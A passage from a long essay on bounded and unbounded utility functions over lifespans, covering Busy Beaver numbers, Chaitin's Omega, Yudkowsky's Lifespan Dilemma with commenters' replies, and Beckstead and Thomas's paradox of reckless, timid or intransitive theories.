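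I think a person who has to choose has good reason to favour the near levels. She knows roughly what 80 years of life are like and what it would mean to lose them, but her wish to distinguish BB(10^5) years from BB(10^6) is based on little more than knowing that one number is larger.

### Functions that a program can calculate

No program can calculate the index function for every lifespan, which is unusual for a utility function. Functions that a program can calculate are much worse at separating Busy Beaver numbers. The two results below follow from known facts about programs. They are not taken from the literature on utility, but their proofs are short enough to check.

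Call a number computable if some program can calculate it to any desired precision, and call U computable if a single program can do this for U(t) at every t. If U is computable, never falls, and approaches a computable supremum, then for every computable function f, however fast it grows, U(BB(n)) falls short of the supremum by less than 1/f(n) for all sufficiently large n.

The proof uses a program that takes n and searches for a lifespan g(n) with a shortfall below 1/f(n). The program can check each lifespan because U(t) and the supremum are both computable, and the search ends because U approaches the supremum. Since g is computable, BB(n) exceeds g(n) for all sufficiently large n, by Aaronson's argument that BB outgrows every computable function. Utility never falls as lifespan increases, so for those n the shortfall at BB(n) is no greater than the shortfall at g(n), which is below 1/f(n).

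The functions t/(t + 100) and 1 − exp(−t/10^100) meet the conditions, as does any function built by the recipe above from levels and weights that a program can list, such as one with levels at 10↑↑1, 10↑↑2, 10↑↑3 and so on. With f(n) = 10↑↑n, the result implies that for large n, agents with these utility functions would give up less than one part in 10↑↑n of their chance of living BB(n) years in exchange for a longer life, however long.

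The result holds only from some n on, so it allows exceptions for individual pairs. Some thousand-state machine halts after exactly BB(1000) steps, and some ten-thousand-state machine halts after exactly BB(10000) steps. Let U(t) be 0 if neither machine has halted by step t, 0.5 if only the smaller one has, and 1 if both have. This function is computable, because a program can run both machines for t steps, and it assigns 0.5 to BB(1000) and 1 to BB(10000). But the program has to contain the two machines, and nobody knows which they are. If a machine with at most a thousand states can carry out the search in the proof for n = 1000, the near-tie already holds at BB(1000).

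The index function does not meet the conditions, so the result does not apply to it. Its supremum, 1, is computable, but its shortfall at BB(n) is 1000/(n + 1000), which never drops below 1/n² for n above 1, so the function itself is not computable. A life of 10↑↑↑4 years illustrates the difficulty. It is longer than the best known lower bound on BB(6), and no upper bound is known, so nobody knows whether such a life reaches BB(6). A program can discover that BB(n) exceeds a given lifespan by finding an n-state machine that halts later, but it cannot in general confirm that no such machine exists.

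The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not require an agent to be able to calculate her utilities, so an uncomputable utility function can satisfy them. Such a function is also quite easy to use when the offers are labelled "BB(1000) years" and "BB(10000) years", but an agent cannot rely on it if she needs a procedure for lifespans described in other ways.

### A function that rises to Chaitin's Omega

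The search in the proof requires the value of the supremum. If that value is unknown, the result can fail even for a computable function. The theory of random programs provides an example.

Take a general-purpose programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. Give a program of k bits the weight 2^−k, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Now define

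U(t) = the sum of 2^−length over all programs that halt within t steps.

A program that halts within t steps has read at most t bits, so only finitely many programs need checking and U(t) is computable. As t grows, U(t) rises towards Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a random program halts.

Omega is not computable. If we had its first n bits, we could run all programs side by side until the total weight of those that had halted reached the value given by those bits. After that, Aaronson explains, no other program of n bits or fewer could halt, because it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Omega. We could therefore use the first n bits to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits, so no program can produce them for every n.

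The shortfall is easier to measure if we define the Busy Beaver function by program length instead of by states. Let BB_L(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most n bits takes. This version also outgrows every computable function, so the earlier result still applies. Suppose a program of at most n bits runs for BB_L(n) steps, and we add a fixed c-bit prefix that simulates it and then takes one more step. The new program has at most n + c bits and halts after more than BB_L(n) steps, so its weight is at least 2^−(n+c) and U(BB_L(n)) does not include it. The shortfall at BB_L(n) is therefore at least 2^−c · 2^−n. Since c is the same for all n, the shortfall exceeds 1/f(n) for all large enough n when f(n) = 3^n.

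No computable bounded function can do much better, because of the 1/δ limit. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) uses a counting argument for a closely related sum, and the same argument works here. Suppose we go through the lifespans in order and mark one whenever utility has risen by 2^−n since the last mark. If utility stays between 0 and 1, there are at most 2^n marks, so their number can be written in about n bits. A program that contains this count, the number n and the rule for U can find the last mark, after which utility never rises by as much as 2^−n again. The program is n + O(log n) bits long, so the last mark comes no later than BB_L of that length.

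Andreev also shows that the extra term only needs to be slightly larger than log₂ n, but that log₂ n itself is not always enough. For the function that rises to Omega, the shortfall at BB_L(n) is therefore 2^−n up to a factor that grows only slightly faster than n.

*Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017), a survey, reports a more precise comparison between U(t) and any computable sequence of fractions that rises to a limit. The sequence's shortfall from its limit becomes negligible compared with that of U(t), unless the limit is itself the halting probability of some general-purpose language, in which case the ratio of the two shortfalls converges to a positive constant. So apart from a constant factor, no computable function leaves more utility for distant lifespans than U(t). An agent can't improve on U(t) by taking the square root of its shortfall, because she would have to know the shortfall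 first.

In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin describes essentially the same approximation. One runs every program of up to N bits for N seconds and adds up the weights of those that halt. The totals rise slowly as N grows, but "you can never know how close you are". Bienvenu and Shen (2011), in *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, express this as a game in which an observer watches such a sequence rise and may announce at any time that it will never rise by more than a further δ. She wins if one of her announcements is never proved wrong and all the amounts she has announced add up to less than a small total fixed in advance. They prove that a program can always win exactly when the limit is not random, in a technical sense that rules out any much shorter description of its digits. Omega is random, so although an agent with this utility function can calculate what any given lifespan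 is worth to her, no program can reliably calculate how much more she could gain.

The improvement is too slight to notice in her actual choices. At BB_L(1000) years, she would give up about 2^−1000 of her chance, or one part in 10^301, for a sufficiently longer life, which is still vastly more than the agent with t/(t + 100) would give up. A machine with 1,000 states takes more than 10,000 bits to describe, so at BB(1000) years the fraction would start with thousands of zeros after the decimal point. To separate BB(1000) from BB(10000) noticeably, a person needs a function that either no program can calculate or nobody knows how to program.

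### Lifespans too large to describe

Reserving most of the utility for lifespans too long for anyone to describe does not change a person's choices among the lifespans she can be offered, although it keeps her from ever being near her supremum. Suppose half of the total weight lies beyond every lifespan that anyone can name. Each nameable lifespan then has half the utility it would have if she had divided the whole weight among them in the same proportions. Halving both utilities leaves U(smaller)/U(larger) unchanged, so she chooses as she would with no reserve. The near-ties depend on how she divides the remaining weight among nameable lifespans, and the 1/δ limit applies to that division too.

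It is also unclear which lifespans are too large to describe. "BB(10^100)" takes only a few symbols to write, although nobody could write out a program that prints the number. Aaronson defines an even faster-growing function, BB₁, by giving the machines access to an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary Turing machine halts. BB₁ eventually exceeds every function that a program could calculate using BB. Under n/(n + 1000), a lifespan of BB₁(1000) years already has almost all the possible utility.

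The agent could measure the index with BB₁ instead, so that BB₁(1000) years gets a utility of 0.5. But BB(1000) and BB(10000) years would then both have low indices, possibly the same one, and she would hardly care which she got. Machines with an oracle for the halting problem of the BB₁ machines define BB₂, which grows faster still, and the sequence continues. In Aaronson's view, two experts competing to name the larger number would soon be arguing about which axioms of set theory to allow.

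### A separate reward for living for ever

An endless life is longer than every finite one, so a bounded utility function can give it a higher utility than any of them. One proposal sets U(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ) for a finite life of length t and gives endless life a utility of 2. An agent with this function would give up any finite life, including one of BB(10000) years, for a 50% chance of living forever. If endless life has utility 1 + r instead, a chance of 1/(1 + r) is enough to outweigh any finite life, which is about 99% when r = 0.01.

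Such a function fits Yudkowsky's stated preference about an 80.0001% chance of living N years. Suppose the utility of finite lives approaches 100 as they get longer, a googolplex years has utility 99, and endless life has utility 101. The 80.0001% chance of N years is then worth at most 80.0001, while an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of a googolplex years is worth about 80.8. His preference conflicted with a bounded function earlier only because the utility of finite lives was assumed to approach that of endless life.

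The reward does not help separate BB(1000) from BB(10000), since it leaves the ratio of their utilities unchanged. It may even make the longer finite life seem less important. With τ = 10^100 years and a reward of 1, the agent would rather have BB(1000) years with a one-in-a-googol chance that her life never ends than a guaranteed BB(10000) years. She behaves almost like a Hausner agent who puts immortality above every finite life, but she does not violate the continuity axiom.

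Critics object that the function is discontinuous in another sense. An endless life and a life of N years can be identical for the first N years, so a large enough N makes them match over any given period. If the value of a life comes from what happens during it, the utility of an N-year life should approach the utility of an endless life as N grows. The von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom does not require this, because it concerns changes in probability rather than lifespan.

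A defender can reply that every finite life ends in death, which may be bad in itself however late it comes. This is a reasonable reason for some reward, but it seems a poor reason for a reward of 1, which would make a death after BB(10000) years as bad as all those years were good.

The upward jump has a practical advantage over a downward one. Suppose the agent can choose the year she dies, or choose never to die. With the upward jump, never dying is her best option. If endless life were worth less than the value that long finite lives approach, she might have no best option, because for every year she could choose, a later one would be better.

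"For ever" is also imprecise. Bricker points out in *On Living Forever* (1985) that an unending sequence of years has only the smallest of Cantor's infinite sizes. If longer infinite lives are possible, someone who wants to live for ever has to say which she means. If each had a separate reward, the 1/δ limit would apply again, and some infinite lives would be nearly tied too.

A person who takes "for ever" to mean "for a long enough finite time" cannot use the reward. She would restate Yudkowsky's preference to say that for every N there is some M such that she prefers an 80% chance of M years together with a 0.0001% chance of a googolplex years to an 80.0001% chance of N years. A bounded function would bring back the earlier conflict, because M years cannot be worth more than the supremum, which was the value of endless life in that conflict. Her preference therefore requires an unbounded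 function, which also leads to gambles on tiny chances.

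## The Lifespan Dilemma

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, used gambles with tiny chances of success to argue against unbounded utility functions. Suppose a person with such a function has an 80% chance of some very long life. For her, a large enough finite prize makes any chance worth taking, so she should give up her 80% chance for a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of a sufficiently longer life. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes, so she is practically certain to die if she accepts. Dai considered it absurd that she should take this gamble.

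In *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky challenges the idea that such a gamble is easy to refuse. He reaches an equally bad one through a long series of small trades, each of which looks excellent.

### Two billion bargains

The tempter first repeats his offer of 10↑↑4 years in place of 10↑↑3 for a penny, but this time he also multiplies her 80% chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992%. The next trade is free. It raises the lifespan to 10↑↑5 years and multiplies her chance by 0.999999 again. Every further trade does the same, adding another 10 to the tower of exponents and reducing her chance by a millionth of its current value.

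The tempter compares this with money. Eight factors of ten would turn $1 into $100 million, while the first trade alone multiplies her lifespan by almost 10↑↑3 factors of ten. She keeps accepting trades until she has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of living 10↑↑2,302,360,800 years.

Logarithms confirm the figure. After k trades her chance is 0.8 × 0.999999^k, and setting this equal to 10^−1000 gives

k = (1000 · ln 10 + ln 0.8) / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798.

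She started with three tens, so the tower should have 2,302,360,801 of them. Yudkowsky's figure is one lower, which changes her chance by about a millionth.

The tempter now offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, and she gladly pays. She has the gamble she started with and is two cents poorer. At every step she preferred the new gamble to the old one, but she also prefers the first gamble to the last. Her preferences can't all be part of one transitive ranking, so an agent who maximises expected utility can't have them.

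She might decide never to accept such a series of offers again. The tempter therefore improves her position for free, to an 80% chance of 10↑↑10 years, and makes a new kind of offer. For a penny, she can have 10↑↑(10↑↑10) years, which is 10↑↑↑3, if she lets him multiply her chance by 0.9999999999, reducing it to 79.999999992%. That life is far longer than the one at the end of the first series, and she would keep nearly all of her original chance.

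Refusing this offer would be hard to reconcile with her earlier choices. In the first series, she gave up a millionth of her chance for each extra storey. Now she can have 10↑↑10 − 10 extra storeys by giving up a ten-thousandth as much. But if she accepts, the tempter will repeat this offer too, and he can later make offers using faster-growing functions. About 126 million trades of the new kind would lower her chance only to 79%, but enough of them would lower it below any positive level.

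### How much better each life must be

Let U₀ be the utility of the starting lifespan and Uₖ the utility of the lifespan after k trades. When an agent with chance p accepts the next trade, she values a chance of 0.999999p of the new lifespan at least as much as a chance p of the old one. Dividing by p gives

Uₖ₊₁ ≥ Uₖ / 0.999999, and therefore Uₖ ≥ U₀ / 0.999999^k.

Her utility grows by at least a millionth of itself with each trade, so it at least doubles every 700,000 trades. If she would accept every trade in an endless series, her utility eventually exceeds any given number, so her utility function is unbounded. The proof works for any fixed proportional cut, however small, and doesn't depend on how fast the lifespans grow.

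The proof also shows why each trade is so hard to turn down. To refuse one, she must believe that the exponentially longer life is less than 0.0001% better than the one she has. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think the improvement is much larger. He measures lifespans in computing operations, and notes that simulating every possible mind with a quadrillion bits takes about 2^quadrillion times the resources of simulating one. Exponentiating her lifespan would thus let her explore a whole space of possible minds, of which hers had been only one. But this is a claim about how many more experiences she could have, and a bounded agent can accept it and still care very little about the additional ones.

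An agent with a bounded utility function can still accept all 2.3 billion trades, because the series is finite. Its utility must rise by a factor of about 8 × 10^999 between the first lifespan and the last, which is possible if the function assigns 10↑↑3 years less than about 10^−1000 of its supremum. Such an agent would accept the same near-certain death as an agent with an unbounded function.

Conversely, some unbounded functions rise too slowly for an agent to accept every offer in the first series. Suppose an agent assigns utility h to a tower of h tens. One more storey then raises her utility by a fraction 1/h, which outweighs losing a millionth of her chance of survival only until the tower is about a million storeys high. She stops accepting offers at that point, with a 29% chance of survival. But she accepts the tempter's second kind of offer at once, because it raises her utility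 from 10 to 10↑↑10.

One commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* suggested matching the utility function to the tempter's notation, with logarithms for exponentials, repeated logarithms for towers, and an inverse Busy Beaver function for Busy Beaver numbers. Another commenter, Joanna Morningstar, replied that this works only if the result is bounded, because otherwise she could find a function that grows fast enough to make the agent accept a chance of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma* (2012), Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous steven0461 similarly suggest that rejecting the gamble however long the promised lifespan seems to require either a bounded function or some alternative to maximising expected utility. Giving up expected utility has its own problems, because a similar trilemma applies to many other theories.

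The dilemma also depends on the size of the cuts. Suppose the first trade removes a millionth of her chance and each later trade removes half the fraction that the previous one did. The cuts then add up to less than two millionths, and her chance never falls below 79.9998%. A bounded agent can accept every trade in this endless series, and few people would find that troubling. To push her chance toward zero, the tempter needs cuts whose sum grows without limit, as it does when every trade removes the same fraction.

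### Where a bounded agent stops

Take an agent whose starting lifespan already has 99% of the supremum. Her utility can rise by at most a factor of 1/0.99, and each trade must raise it by at least 1/0.999999, so she accepts at most

ln(1/0.99) / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 10,050 trades.

Her chance of survival also can't fall below 0.792. Her expected utility starts at 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.792, and no trade she accepts can lower it. Since no lifespan has a utility above 1, that chance can never be less than her expected utility. The same limit applies to the second kind of trade, to any mixture of the two, and to a single offer of an enormous lifespan. If the tempter makes smaller cuts, he can make more trades with her, but he still can't push her chance below 0.792.

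| Share of the supremum at 10↑↑3 years | Most trades she can accept | Lowest possible chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,050 | 79.2% |
| 90% | 105,360 | 72% |
| 50% | 693,146 | 40% |
| 1% | 4,605,167 | 0.8% |

Most bounded agents stop long before these limits. The agents with utility functions 1 − exp(−t/10^100) and n/(n + 1000), who would not pay a penny for 10↑↑4 years, refuse the first trade. Since the last tower in the first series is still below BB(6), all 2.3 billion exponentiations add no utility for the agent with the index function.

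Suppose instead that an agent assigns utility h/(h + 1000) to living 10↑↑h years, so that the starting lifespan has a utility of only 3/1003. Her floor is only 0.24%, but she stops far above it. She accepts 31,124 trades and then refuses, with a 77.5% chance of living 10↑↑31,127 years. The last trade she accepts raises the utility of her lifespan by 1.000015 parts per million. The one she refuses would have raised it by 0.99995 parts per million, slightly less than the fraction of her chance she would have had to give up.

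The offer contains no reason for her to stop there. The tempter again takes the same proportion of her chance and adds one storey, and she can't picture the difference between 31,127 storeys and 31,128. When a commenter said he would probably stop at around 79%, another asked why he would accept 78.5% but not a trillionth of a percentage point less. A third replied that everyone's preferences are arbitrary in this way.

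A better answer is that the exact stopping point hardly matters, because the gain and loss in expected utility from each trade near it almost cancel out. If the agent in the example stopped a thousand trades too early or too late, she would lose about 0.003% of her expected utility. She has to defend only a utility function on which the gains shrink, not the choice of trade 31,125 in particular. On any such function, the gains from further trades eventually fall below the losses. Her function still gives uncomfortably little weight to an exponentially longer life, wherever she stops.

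Another commenter proposed a cut-off at 75%, because people can feel the difference between 80% and 75%. Reaching it would take 64,538 trades. If the person accepts every trade down to 75% and refuses any lower chance whatever the prize, her utility function must reach its maximum at 10↑↑64,541 years, because she would give up no probability for a longer life. Independence also requires her cut-off to move with her starting point. If she had started with a 40% chance, she should have stopped at 37.5%. If she insists on 75% wherever she starts, she is following a rule about probabilities that no utility function over lifespans can reproduce.

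A person who doesn't want to choose when to stop could leave it to chance. One suggestion was to accept each new offer with a probability of 99.999%. She would then make about 100,000 trades on average and survive with a probability of about 73%. But stopping at random is a lottery over fixed stopping points, so its expected utility can't be higher than that of the best fixed point.

Another suggestion was to ignore the best 5% of outcomes and average the rest. This doesn't help much for someone who counts years. As long as her chance of survival is above 5%, some of the enormous lifespan remains in the average, so she keeps trading. She would make nearly 2.8 million trades and stop with a chance of roughly 5%.

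Giving death a utility of minus infinity also fails, because the original gamble already includes a 20% chance of death. That gamble and every later one would have an expected utility of minus infinity, so she could not rank them. In practice, people don't treat death as infinitely bad, since they accept a small risk of it when they cross a road to buy a newspaper.

### Tenfold cuts and Busy Beaver lifespans

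A commenter suggested that the utility of a very long life might grow only as fast as the length of the shortest program that outputs a number of that size. Utility would then rise extremely slowly. Every power tower in the first series has a short program, so the agent would probably refuse the tempter's trades early, even though her utility has no upper limit.

Dai answered that his argument applies to any unbounded function, and that the tempter would only need lifespans that no program can compute. When asked how the tempter could describe such lifespans, Dai proposed BB(10^n). A program that outputs a number as large as BB(10^n) has a size of about 10^n, so raising n by 1 makes it ten times as large. An agent with this utility function should therefore accept a tenfold cut in her chance each time n rises by 1.

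The series is much shorter than Yudkowsky's. If she starts with an 80% chance of BB(10^3) years, one trade leaves her with an 8% chance of BB(10^4) years and the next with a 0.8% chance of BB(10^5) years. A thousand trades bring her chance below 1 in 10^1000. (With utility exactly proportional to 10^n she is indifferent at each step, and a slightly smaller cut would make her accept.)

These trades are less appealing than the original ones, because a person notices at once when her chance of survival falls from 80% to 8%. In return, her lifespan increases by more than the tempter could express with arrows. Dai added that if no such description would convince her to accept the tenfold cut, her utility function is effectively bounded. For example, the agent with utility n/(n + 1000) refuses every one of these trades, because multiplying the index by ten always multiplies her utility by less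 than ten.

### Replies to the dilemma

Yudkowsky did not claim to have a solution. He thought other well-known puzzles about adding up very large numbers of small benefits or harms had obvious answers, but he wrote that the Lifespan Dilemma "actually confuses me". His confusion is understandable, because placing no upper bound on the value of a longer life commits him to taking such gambles, and he found that conclusion hard to accept.

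Some commenters on *The Lifespan Dilemma* accepted the trades it describes. One argued that a 10% chance of ten simulations of himself is as good as one simulation for certain, and that living ten times as long is at least as good as having ten simulations, since he could occasionally erase his memory. It follows that he should accept a tenth of the chance in exchange for ten times the lifespan. The argument is valid, but its first premise already assumes that ten copies are worth ten times as much as one. Someone with bounded preferences would reject that premise for a large enough number of copies.

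Others appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. A few versions of the person would then certainly enjoy the immense lifespan, and one commenter pointed out that they could use a little of it to simulate all the versions who had died. At the end of the first series, even 10^1000 simulations of 10↑↑3 years each would take up a negligible part of the survivor's life. But the simulations change the outcome, since the losers then survive. The argument also requires the tempter to settle her fate by a quantum event, and he could use an ordinary coin instead. If the simulations are impossible, she still has to decide how much a life in a branch of tiny weight is worth, which is the original question.

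People can also be enthusiastic about the trades because they forget how good the first gamble was. A commenter welcomed the power to emulate every possible universe as complex as ours, and Dai reminded him that he already had an 80% chance of that before the tempter appeared. If he accepted the trades, he would almost certainly end up without that power, in return for a tiny chance of something larger but still finite.

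Those who want to refuse must justify having a bounded function. One commenter argued from physics that a finite amount of matter can hold only a finite amount of information, and so allows only a finite variety of enjoyment. But the tempter promises that memory and other resources will never run out, and the commenter eventually conceded that physical limits don't resolve the dilemma. Another, pengvado, objected to adopting a bound merely to escape the dilemma, because a person who cares about something without limit would then be pursuing something other than what she wants. Dai asked in reply whether moral arguments might change what a person wants. If they can, the absurd decisions that an unbounded function produces are a fair argument against having one.

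Dai's point seems right if her unbounded function was a guess, extrapolated from her preferences about lifespans she can understand. People have some firm preferences but don't find a complete utility function by introspection. They fill in the rest, and the dilemma gives them evidence about how to do so.

Other commenters doubted that intuitions about these lifespans are consistent with one another. One, citing the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene, said that the approval of each trade comes from biological processes that were never going to add up to a theory, and recommended refusing some step arbitrarily. Another said that he would probably give the same answer about a tower of four tens as about a tower of six. If her approval works this way, that would explain why she keeps accepting the trades but give her no reason to think she should, because her approval would carry little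 information about the value of any particular extension.

People also might not want to live for so long. A commenter wrote a dialogue in which a human asks the tempter whether she may kill herself if she gets tired of life. The tempter says no, because with even a one-in-a-billion chance of suicide in every 10^10 years, she would almost certainly die long before the end. Without that option, she might be committing herself to an unimaginably long period of misery. The tempter offers her drugs to keep her happy. Yudkowsky replied that she would need only fun, and he had argued elsewhere that a mind with growing resources never runs out of fun.

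Suppose the tempter does let her leave, and the chance stays at one in a billion for every 10^10 years. If she values her life by the years she actually lives, an offer of t years is worth

10^19 · (1 − exp(−t/10^19))

years to her on average. This is an exponential function with τ = 10^19 years, and it is bounded even though she values every year equally. She would refuse the very first trade, because she doesn't expect to use more than a tiny part of the 10↑↑3 years she already has.

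The result depends on the chance of suicide staying constant. Another commenter thought the probability of her ever choosing to die would likely stay well below 1, however long she lived. If there is a 1% chance that she would never want to leave, an offer of t years is worth at least t/100 years to her. That value has no upper limit, so she would again accept every trade. No human has lived even two centuries, so nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

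## The devil's tickets: reckless, timid or intransitive

The argument that endless trades require an unbounded utility function applies only to people who maximise expected utility. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that ranking lotteries in some other way doesn't avoid the problem. Their devil makes far more modest offers than Yudkowsky's tempter.

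### Fifty thousand trades

God gives a dying woman a ticket good for one more year of happy life. There is no afterlife. The devil offers to swap her ticket for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n trades, she holds a ticket that gives 10^n years with probability 0.999^n.

| Trades | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
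|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the years she could get by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999, so her expected lifespan grows by a factor of 9.99. Refusing any one trade seems overcautious, but if she makes all 50,000, she will almost certainly die that night.

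### The three options and the proof

Beckstead and Thomas consider theories that rank prospects, their word for lotteries. In most of their examples, a prospect gives a person some payoff with a stated probability and nothing otherwise.

A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, however small, there is some finite payoff y for which it ranks a chance p of y above getting x for certain.

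The definition of timidity relies on a standard of closeness, a rule for when two positive numbers count as close. The rule can be arbitrarily strict, provided that closeness is mutual and that the numbers close to any given number include a small interval around it. A theory is timid if, under every such rule, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities p and q, with p larger than q, such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff, however large.

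Finally, a theory is non-transitive if it ranks some prospect A above B, and B above C, without ranking A above C.

Every theory must have at least one of these properties. If a theory is not timid, then under some standard of closeness, a large enough payoff always makes up for a small cut in probability. Take any payoff x for certain and any target probability, such as one in a trillion. Choose probabilities that descend from 1 to the target, each close to the one before. Some payoff y₁ at the first reduced probability is better than x for certain, some y₂ at the next is better than that, and so on down to the target. If the theory is transitive, the last prospect is better than x for certain. Since x and the target could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

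The list has to be finite, and the small interval around each number makes this possible. Without these intervals, the permitted cuts could get smaller and smaller, so that the chance approached 50%, say, without ever falling below it. But once the chance is inside the interval around 50%, one cut brings it to exactly 50% and another takes it lower.

The proof doesn't use utilities, averages, independence or continuity, and it doesn't require that a person can compare every pair of prospects. The fixed-cut proof in the Lifespan Dilemma was about the shape of a utility function, but this one also covers people who have none. It does require the standard of closeness to be the same for all payoffs, which rules out a series of ever-shrinking cuts.

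### Where a bounded agent hands back the pen

For people who maximise expected utility, choosing between recklessness and timidity is the same as choosing between an unbounded and a bounded utility function. Suppose U has a supremum of 1, and let p and q be any two probabilities with p slightly larger than q. Some lifespan x has a utility of at least q/p, so a chance p of x has an expected utility of at least q. A chance q of anything else has an expected utility of at most q, so the agent has no reason to trade the first chance for the second.

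Consider U(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ = one million years.

| Trades | Years | Chance | Utility of the years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.99501 | 0.09516 | 0.09469 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.99401 | 0.63212 | 0.62834 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.99302 | 0.99995 | 0.99298 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.99203 | 1.00000 | 0.99203 |

She makes seven trades and keeps a 99.3% chance of ten million years. She refuses the eighth, for 100 million years, because it could raise the utility of her lifespan by only about 5 parts in 100,000 and would take away a thousandth of her chance. She would still refuse if the devil offered BB(10000) years instead. With this function, she also turns down a 79% chance of any lifespan, however long, once she has an 80% chance of about 4.4 million years.

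"Timid" can be a misleading name for such an agent, because timidity guarantees only that she would refuse a trade at some level of payoff. If τ is 10^100 years, she makes 101 trades and stops with a ticket that has a 90.4% chance of paying out. If τ is 10^50,000 years, she makes all 50,000 trades, just as some bounded agents would accept the tempter's whole first series.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes by transforming the probabilities. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, this doesn't prevent recklessness unless utility is bounded too. Suppose a woman's utility is the number of years she lives, and she squares every probability of success. The last ticket is still worth more than 10^49,956 years to her, and she makes every trade.

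Another idea is to ignore very small probabilities, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. The simple version fails because any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. A half chance of ten happy years, for example, is made up of countless ways those years might go, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring the best and worst tails of a prospect, except to break ties. If each tail has a probability of 1 in 100,000, an agent who counts years makes 11,507 trades. She avoids recklessness by the definition, even though she stops with almost exactly a 1 in 100,000 chance of survival.

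### What timidity costs

The obvious objection to bounded utility is that it requires refusing one of the devil's trades. A defender can answer that a small loss of probability matters a great deal when the payoff is already enormous. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the loss is also improbable.

A raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone redesigns the rescue so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the remaining case. This seems a clear improvement. A second redesign raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every step is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first. But a timid theory must sometimes deny that a slightly smaller chance of a much larger payoff is better.

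A bounded agent has to reject one of the steps, and her refusal can look strange under the exponential function with τ = one million years. Suppose she has a 9.9% chance of 100 million years and a 0.1% chance of 9,999,999 years. Someone offers to turn the 100 million years into a billion if she gives up one of the 9,999,999 years. She refuses, because the extra 900 million years add about 4 × 10^−45 to her expected utility and the lost year subtracts about 5 × 10^−14. I find this harder to accept than her refusal of the eighth ticket, because here she isn't protecting her chance of survival.

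Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point with a fair coin. Heads brings 10^10 years of happy life, and tails brings an hour of misery. If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the upper limit, a bounded agent would not consider it better to get 10^80 years on heads with one more second of misery on tails. The bounded agent similarly refused to pay a penny for a longer life, and the same replies apply here.

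Timid theories also make the value of an option depend on events that the choice can't affect, and they recommend some long shots too. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a society is almost certain that its past was as good as its present. Because a good past would leave little room for improvement below the bound, a bounded evaluator may prefer an option that helps a few people in the unlikely event that the past was worse to one that helps everybody in the likely event that it was as good.

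Bad outcomes may be the most serious difficulty. A utility function that is bounded on both sides has a lower limit, so after enough years of suffering, further years hardly count. Let t years of suffering have a utility of −(1 − exp(−t/τ)), again with τ = one million years. An agent with this function prefers a 79% chance of 10^1,000 years of suffering to an 80% chance of ten million years. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate, and few people would disagree. A person could keep the upper limit and drop the lower one, but she would then be reckless about suffering, accepting a thousand years of it for certain to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently longer period.

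### What recklessness costs

Beckstead and Thomas accept that our horror of reckless choices may be unreliable, because nobody can picture the payoffs and anyone who heard such an offer in real life would suspect a trick. They therefore look for objections to recklessness that don't rest on horror.

One objection to reckless theories is that a transitive one must violate one of two dominance principles. The first is that prospect A is at least as good as prospect B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. The second is that A is better than B if A is better than every outcome B could have.

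A reckless agent who counts years of life prefers a half chance of 4 years to one year for certain, a quarter chance of 32 years to 4 years for certain, and an eighth chance of 512 years to 32 years for certain. This list can continue forever, and its chances can be combined into a single gamble with a half chance of 4 years, a quarter chance of 32, an eighth chance of 512, and so on. By the first principle, the gamble is at least as good as the quarter chance of 32 years alone, which is better than 4 years for certain. It is also at least as good as the eighth chance of 512 years alone, which is better than 32 years for certain. The same reasoning shows that the gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. By the second principle, it is then better than itself, which is impossible.

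The construction works for any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, because recklessness guarantees a suitable next payoff at each step. With a bounded utility function, the list of payoffs must end, because each payoff would need more than 2, then 4, then 8 times the utility of the one before, and no payoff can have a utility above the supremum. Series of bets that exploit an unbounded utility function belong to the same family as the St Petersburg gamble, its best-known member.

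Another objection to recklessness is that it makes an agent what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity-obsessed. Suppose a reckless agent can have BB(10000) years of life for certain. However small a probability we choose, she prefers that chance of some longer finite life. Living forever is better still, so she also prefers the same tiny chance of living forever to the certain BB(10000) years. Under slightly stronger assumptions, she will give up every finite good she has for any increase, however small, in her chance of an infinite payoff. A bounded agent who assigns a separate reward to endless life avoids this obsession, because she won't trade a long finite life for a small enough chance of living forever.

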